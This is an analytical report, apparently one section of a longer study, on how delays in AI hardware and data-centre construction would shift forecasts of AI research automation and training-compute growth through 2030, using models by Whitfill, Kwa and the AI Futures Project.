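Once each combination of model and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The figure rose to 95 percent after a correction for the fact that Llama models of every size were trained on the same amount of text. But most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, the lines flatten somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive.

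The experiment also shows only how time horizons respond to compute when algorithms stay the same. It doesn't test the more disputed equation, in which algorithmic progress slows when experiments lack compute, and the full delay depends on that equation. Past trends can't settle whether it holds either, because compute, research staff and time horizons all grew together.

### Why the projected delays are so long

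For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. The forecast implies that compute will grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, AI completes one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It completes them at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

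The delays are this long because growth slows permanently. AI reaches 80 percent reliability on a given task length later than it reaches 50 percent, so more of the progress toward 80 percent falls in the slow period. If the flattening seen in the largest Llama and Qwen models is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

These figures do not apply to a data center that opens a year late. In the same model, a single one-year pause in all research compute delays later milestones by at most one year. It delays the earliest ones by less, because algorithms take some months to respond to a change in compute.

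The model also assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional compute. Some researchers expect one, but it can't happen in the second equation, where compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecasts hold only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins.

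Adding human researchers to the model, but still no AI researchers, changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth rate of compute lowers the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause in compute growth would delay progress in the time horizon by about eleven months.

Recent data also cast doubt on the assumption of constant growth. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions that time horizons have more recently doubled about every four months. If they were still growing in strict proportion to compute, compute growth would have had to rise from 4x to about 11x a year, and no estimate of OpenAI's compute shows such a rise. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, suggests that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting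 tasks and receiving a score. They could scale it up quickly only while it was a small part of total training, so he expected growth to return toward its long-run average.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's model, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, includes AI researchers. He published it in February 2026 as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which had 33 parameters. It forecasts *f*, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. Software efficiency *S*, which is the gain from algorithms, improves according to

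d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

Here *L* is human labor and *C* is compute. Once AI handles half of the tasks, people can focus on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labor. At 99 percent automation, each gets 100 times as much. Even then people remain the bottleneck, because Kwa assumes that AI never automates everything and that progress on one task can't substitute for progress on another.

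Automation in turn depends on effective compute:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*H*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*)

*H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation spreads. Under Kwa's range for *v*, going from 50 to 73 percent automation could take from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

A shortage of compute therefore makes the best AI less capable and reduces the number of experiments researchers can run. The second effect is large because Kwa gives compute much more weight than labor, which has only 12 to 35 percent of their combined exponent.

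Compute in Kwa's model grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and 2x in 2030, after which the annual growth factor declines steadily to 1.25x by 2058. Human labor doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10 percent a year after that. On these inputs, the median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. A forecaster who attributes the slowdown in compute growth after 2029 to late power plants would count that delay twice by subtracting it again.

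### Rerunning Kwa's model with a pause in compute

Kwa tested how the result changes with each uncertain parameter but did not publish a test with delayed hardware. The table gives an approximate one, which this report's author, not METR, calculated using the midpoint of each parameter range. In this test, compute stays flat from January 2027 for one or two years and then follows Kwa's path with the same delay, while human labor grows as planned.

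| AI research automated | Date without a pause | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | November 2027 | 8 months late | 15 months late |
| 90% | March 2029 | 10 months late | 20 months late |
| 99% | early 2033 | 11 to 12 months late | 23 months late |

The simple formula gave a delay of four and a half months for the same growth rates of 2.6x and 5x. Most of the difference comes from the lost experiments. If software efficiency had stayed on its original path, the one-year pause would have delayed 99 percent automation by only about five months.

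The delay is shorter for the earlier milestones because research does not stop immediately. In this calculation, software efficiency still grows 3x during 2027, compared with about 4.3x without the pause. But the extra year of research does little to shorten the delay for later milestones. Compute and labor grow so quickly that most of the research effort behind a 2033 milestone takes place in the last few years before it, and the pause delays nearly all of that effort.

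This run uses midpoint values, so its results can differ from the median of many simulations, although its date for 99 percent automation is within a year of Kwa's. A more serious limitation is that software efficiency in the run never improves faster than its starting rate of 5x a year. If AI is already speeding up research well beyond that rate, the milestones come sooner and compute may matter less.

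### How much research depends on compute

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which suggests a delay at the short end of the range. That month he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests a delay at the long end. Both statements can be true if developers use most of their compute to find better algorithms.

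The most detailed recent evidence on AI's contribution comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, AI labor can make up for some missing compute.

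The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4x. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out training compute, but not compute for experiments, as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He has no figures for Anthropic's experimental compute, so his argument rests on what a sensible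 company would do.

For a middle case, Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If R&D compute was due to grow 4x over a year but is delayed by that year, it is a quarter of the planned amount, and software improves at about 54 percent of the planned pace. To restore the planned pace, research labor would have to be about three times as productive as planned.

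The formula also covers a developer that protects its training run by taking chips from experiments. In the earlier example, where all the developer's chips for 2027 arrive a year late, doing this and training for longer cut the lag in training compute from twelve months to three. If the developer had planned for algorithms to improve 6x that year, the same changes would cut the lag in effective compute only from about seven months to about four. This calculation counts only experiments as R&D compute and assumes that research labor grows as planned.

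In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, according to Tadepalli. If compute grows 4x a year, 30 percent of it is about three months of growth. Judging by the researchers' answers, a three-month hardware delay would therefore hurt their work about as much as going back to GPT-5.2.

Late hardware can also reduce the benefit of algorithms that developers have already found, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1x in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the benefit grows steadily between those sizes, a run with 2.6 times less compute loses about another 10 percent of effective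 compute. That is less than a month of progress at Kwa's growth rates. Davidson also expects the effect to be small for his own question, which is whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion without more compute.

### Compute in the AI Futures Model

For decades, forecasters have used compute to predict when advanced AI will arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much training compute would match the human brain's development and when developers could afford it, which gave a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the automation of AI research and predicted 2040, and Epoch AI's similar GATE model predicts 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating his model moves its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

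The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, replaced the comparison with the brain by trends in AI performance. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The group explained the change as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
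| Less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and human labor | 1 year later |
| Experiments added as an input to research | 1 year later |
| Other parameter updates | 1 year later |

The one year attributed to slower inputs covers both compute and labor, so compute alone accounts for less than a year. The next row also matters because the old model let software improve without any compute for experiments, so a forecaster who tested a hardware delay in it would have underestimated the effect.

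In February 2026 the AI Futures Project did a similar calculation when it graded *AI 2027*. It estimated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and labor moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The start moved by more than half a year and the end by about a year, so the delay grows with time, as it does in any slowdown.

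In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead called the model's compute and labor projections "somewhat rough" and said nobody had updated them since December. By August he expected more capital spending on AI than he had in December. Anyone who adjusts the model's dates for construction delays should first update its compute path, since the extra spending may outweigh the delay.

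The August version also simulates the training of the leading company's model, so a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a model with it. This change somewhat slowed the simulated progress after full coding automation, and it lets users test the effect of having less compute.

Other revisions have been larger than the effect of a typical hardware delay. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December 2025 and April 2026.

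### Milestones that come before the delay

A hardware delay in 2028 can't postpone a capability that arrives in 2027. This matters in practice because *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. It defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

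The forecasters' main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that it implied a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. Filtering the AI Futures Model for simulations that match this acceleration gives a median of February 2027. Simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of them extend recent trends in reported productivity or in the share of automated tasks without explicitly including compute, so they implicitly assume that hardware keeps arriving much as it did while the trend formed.

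For a milestone in September 2027, the relevant hardware is what companies already have running or will install in the first half of that year. Two of the largest planned sites, Goodnight and Cedar Rapids, are due in October and November, too late to contribute even if they open on time. Under the effective-compute formula with Kwa's growth rates, a milestone due at the start of September would be about four and a half months late if compute growth stopped in January 2027, and just over a month late if it stopped in July.

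The rerun of Kwa's model shows the same pattern. If the one-year pause begins in January 2028 instead of January 2027, 75 percent automation still arrives in November 2027, and 90 percent arrives eight months late instead of ten.

Late hardware could still affect progress after a milestone. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, once AI does all the research, better research judgment alone does not usually produce ever-faster progress. With median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. Progress then depends partly on additional compute, so a delay in 2028 could lengthen the time between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before even without more compute, so a delay would matter much less.

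The 2027 forecast may also be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Tadepalli considers superintelligence in 2027 unlikely, partly because of the role of experimental compute. He also argues that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that beats experts in other fields, where data are harder to collect. He notes that Google DeepMind recently caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, which would be surprising if better internal AI gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage.

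Milestones that are further away therefore tend to be more sensitive to hardware delays. If AI labor drives most of the acceleration, important milestones come soon, and delayed data centers have little time to affect them. If experimental compute drives much of it, the milestones probably come later, and a hardware delay postpones them by most of its length.

A forecaster who is unsure when a milestone will arrive should apply the delay to each possible date separately, not to the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2029. A hardware delay that begins in January 2028 and eventually grows to nine months doesn't change the median, which falls before 2028, but it moves the 80 percent date to about September 2030.

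## A worked adjustment of one projection to 2030

This section adjusts a projection of the training compute used in the largest run that any developer completes by the end of 2030. The total includes both pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and later reinforcement learning. Most of the inputs come from earlier sections. The probabilities and ranges are the author's judgment, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

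### The starting level

If training compute grew 4x per year from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025), it would reach almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 10³⁰ by the end of 2030. However, there is no public evidence of a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) put the training compute of the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. After Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models, Nesov suggested in his reply to backslashN that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have needed only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

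Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best internal model of November has a pretraining loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Either a larger training run or better algorithms would explain the drop.

A reasonable central estimate is 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, with an 80 percent range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷. The central estimate is about a year behind the trend line through Grok 4. Starting from this lower level already accounts for that year, so deducting it again as a delay would count it twice.

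At a third of peak speed, 76,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of this size in seven and a half months. That much hardware is only 2 to 3 percent of what OpenAI probably had in mid-2026.

### Unadjusted growth and the constraint in each year

Growth of 4x a year for four years multiplies compute by 256, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030. The table compares this path with Nesov's estimates for pretraining, which he made before Kaplan's disclosure.

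| Year | 4x path (FLOP) | Nesov's estimate (FLOP) | Power Nesov assumes for the run | Likely binding constraint on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.3 GW | advanced chips |
| 2027 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1 GW | advanced chips and packaging |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 GW | chips, and power at the largest sites |
| 2029 | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 5 GW | power and finance |
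| 2030 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ | 7 GW | finance and the developer's share of world chips |

The last column is a judgment based on the lead times and financing described earlier. The two paths stay close until 2029. They differ in 2030 mostly because Nesov assumes a three-month run. The same 7 GW of Rubin chips could complete the unadjusted path's 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little under eight months, so the hardware for that path is plausible, though a developer would have to commit it for that long.

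Nesov's fourfold increase in 2029 depends on Rubin replacing Blackwell, because Rubin delivers about 2.5 times as much 8-bit computing per gigawatt. If the 5 GW still held Blackwell chips, the run would be about eight months behind his projection even if every building were open.

Developers may also not want runs this large. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. A shortage of data could also discourage large runs. Nesov assumes 200 trillion tokens (word fragments) of unique training data, a tenth of what his 2030 model would ideally use. Repeating data can fill much of the gap, and *Slowdown After 2028* cites a finding that using the same data up to five times does little harm.

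The calculation allows for such choices, and for supply that beats expectations, by giving annual growth an 80 percent range of 3.2x to 5x before any hardware delay. Over four years, either end changes the result by a factor of 2.4. The upper end is possible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026. But a 10 percent surprise in supply equals less than one month of growth at 4x, so reaching 5x would take several years of such surprises or a larger share of chips for each run.

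### Late sites and the remaining workarounds

The 4x trend already includes usual data center delays. For sites due in 2027 and 2028, suppose that 25 percent of planned capacity opens on time, 25 percent three months late, 25 percent six months late, 15 percent a year late and 10 percent two years late. The average delay is six and a half months, but a developer planning 4x growth would have 60 percent of its planned compute, which puts it only four and a half months behind.

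Part of that is already in the trend. If the 26 percent of capacity that Sightline found late in 2025 was six months late, past delays set capacity back by about one month. The new deduction for late sites is therefore about three months.

Workarounds can probably recover that much. This calculation uses only 1.5x of the 2.9x reserve in the earlier example, to leave enough chips for experiments, and that recovers three and a half months. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4 each month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the full site could complete the 2028 run on the 4x path in three to four months. Epoch AI has since moved the date it expects the site to reach full capacity to May 2028, which would still leave enough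 time for the run.

Lower precision could help or hurt. Nesov notes that Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while earlier Nvidia chips were twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A developer that kept training in 16 bits would get less than a quarter of Rubin's rated 8-bit speed, so most developers will probably switch to 8 bits.

Deliberate pauses need a separate adjustment. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Amodei's words in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If compute grows 4x a year, a six-week delay reduces the compute available at a given date by 15 percent. If each of four yearly generations were delayed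 another six weeks, and each depended on the one before, the largest run of 2030 would be five and a half months behind schedule. The cases below assume no such repeated pauses.

### Four cases

| Case | Probability (author's judgment) | Largest run by end of 2030 (FLOP) | Months behind the 4x path |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 0 |
| Shift of six months | 30% | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 6 |
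| Shift of 18 months | 15% | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 18 |
| Slowdown after 2028 | 25% | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 12, and growing |

In the first case, sites are late as described, but workarounds make up for the delays. This could easily happen because today's runs use such a small share of a developer's chips.

A six-month shift would require a hardware delay of nine or ten months, because workarounds recover about three and a half. A packaging shortage or a difficult start for Rubin could cause such a delay. Construction delays would add little, because most buildings would still be ready before their chips arrived.

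The 18-month shift requires hardware to be more than 21 months late. That is close to the longest delays recorded for exascale supercomputers, and it would have to affect every leading developer. Google's TPUs make such a widespread delay less likely, but they depend on TSMC just as Nvidia's chips do.

In the slowdown, training compute grows 4x a year until the end of 2028 and 2x a year afterwards. The 2x rate is between the current 2.5x growth in chip sales and the 1.6x that cloud companies could afford if their spending grew only as fast as their cash flow. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives some reason to expect a slowdown around the end of 2028, because it predicts that most of the capacity based on Rubin Ultra, a chip announced for 2027, will be in place only in 2029.

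Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is more optimistic about the timing. In its middle scenario, training compute grows 4.6x a year up to a $200 billion cluster in 2030, and investment slows only after that. In its conservative scenario, disappointing AI progress stops investment at $30 billion per cluster. If computing power cost the same in both scenarios, the $30 billion cluster would be about 16 months behind the $200 billion one on a trend of 4x a year, even if every building opened on time.

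### The adjusted forecast

Within each case, the uncertainties in the starting level (a factor of 2) and in growth (a factor of 2.4) combine to a factor of about 3.1 in either direction, assuming the two errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives a median of 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with an 80 percent range from 2.4 × 10²⁸ to 4.6 × 10²⁹.

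The median is seven months behind the unadjusted path, and the range runs from 20 months behind to five months ahead. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the starting level and what developers will choose to do. The delay from hardware alone has a median of six months and an 80 percent range of zero to 18 months.

The largest run has a 23 percent chance of exceeding the unadjusted figure and about a 30 percent chance of reaching 2 × 10²⁹, the size that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* judged feasible.

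### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others, including the spread within each case, as they were.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternatives | Median for 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run at end of 2026 | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ or 2 × 10²⁷ | 5.5 × 10²⁸ or 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Annual growth before delay | 4x | 3.2x or 5x | 5.5 × 10²⁸ or 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Workarounds in the two shifts | 1.5x | none or 2.9x | 9.1 × 10²⁸ or 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
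| Probability of the 18-month shift | 15% | 30% or 0% | 8.7 × 10²⁸ or 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Annual growth after a slowdown | 2x | 1.6x or 2.5x | 9.8 × 10²⁸ or 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

The median depends most on the starting level and the growth factor. Changing either can double or halve it, while doubling the chance of the worst delay lowers it by only about a fifth. A credible disclosure of one large run would therefore improve this forecast more than a detailed study of construction schedules would.

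The slowdown's growth rate ranks low partly because the projection stops in 2030. By the end of 2032, four years of growth at 1.6x a year and at 2.5x a year would differ by a factor of six.

### Three common errors

| Error | Correct figure for 2030 (FLOP) | Mistaken figure (FLOP) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducting the same six months twice | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | half the correct figure |
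| Applying Hyperion's slip to the whole trend | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | about a quarter |
| Treating a slowdown as a six-month shift | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | double |

The first error is the double counting described earlier.

The second example uses an actual delay of about a year in the expected opening of Meta's Hyperion data center. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. If that growth continues, the world will have about 110 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Hyperion was once expected to have 4.25 million in January 2028, which would be 4 percent of that total. Without them, the world total would be about two weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. Meta might have to postpone a training run, but another developer could still complete the largest one.

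The third error is easy to make at the end of 2029, because the largest run in the slowdown case would then be six months behind the 4x path, just as it would be after a six-month shift. A forecaster who assumed that 4x growth would resume would overestimate the largest run's compute by a factor of two in 2030 and a factor of eight in 2032.

### Observations for 2027 and 2028

New evidence should change the probabilities in proportion to how much better it fits some cases than others. For example, Epoch AI's September data had QTS Cedar Rapids reaching 3.67 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. Suppose the chance that some site passes 3.5 million by the end of March 2028 is 60 percent in the on-trend and later-slowdown cases, 35 percent with a six-month shift and 12 percent with an 18-month shift. Multiplying each case's probability by the chance of passing in that case, then rescaling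 to total 100 percent, gives the third row of the table. The other rows use similar judgments.

| Observation | On trend | Six-month shift | 18-month shift | Slowdown after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present probabilities | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| 30 June 2027: Colossus 2 is still below 1.8 million H100-equivalents (due February) | 18% | 36% | 31% | 15% |
| 31 March 2028: a site has passed 3.5 million | 40% | 23% | 4% | 33% |
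| 31 March 2028: no site has passed 3.5 million | 22% | 36% | 24% | 18% |
| 31 December 2027: no site runs 100,000 Rubin accelerators | 9% | 37% | 46% | 8% |
| November 2028: chip sales, in computing power, grew less than 2x in a year | 10% | 21% | 18% | 51% |
| 31 December 2028: Hyperion is below 2.8 million | 23% | 32% | 23% | 22% |
| 31 December 2028: a credible estimate puts a finished run at 10²⁸ FLOP or more | 41% | 24% | 1% | 34% |

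Each row starts from the current probabilities. Multiplying several rows together would overstate the evidence, because a Rubin delay could cause more than one of the missed dates.

Even the Cedar Rapids result changes the forecast only modestly. The median rises to 1.3 × 10²⁹ if a site passes 3.5 million in time and falls to 9.6 × 10²⁸ if none does, a difference of two and a half months. Hyperion's date matters even less, because Epoch AI has already moved it to the end of 2028 and the delay comes from a local power shortage.

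Some evidence will arrive sooner. In Epoch AI's June data, the first 990,000 H100-equivalents at Cedar Rapids were due in mid-November 2026, and Fairwater Wisconsin was due to double to 890,000 in February 2027. If the first phase at Cedar Rapids is still not running in spring 2027, the November date for the full site is unlikely to hold. Microsoft's expansion at Abilene was due to reach 740,000 in September 2027 and 1.5 million in November, and Stargate UAE was due to reach 2 million in January 2028. If three or more of these sites are over six months late, a shared cause is likely, and the 18-month shift should get at least twice its present probability.

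Developers' shares of world compute, which Epoch AI now estimates for five companies, are a better early sign of the slowdown than opening dates, since sites due in 2028 already have funding or are under construction. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined share passes 40 percent by the end of 2028 while chip sales grow less than 2.5x a year, neither company can keep quadrupling its compute for much longer.
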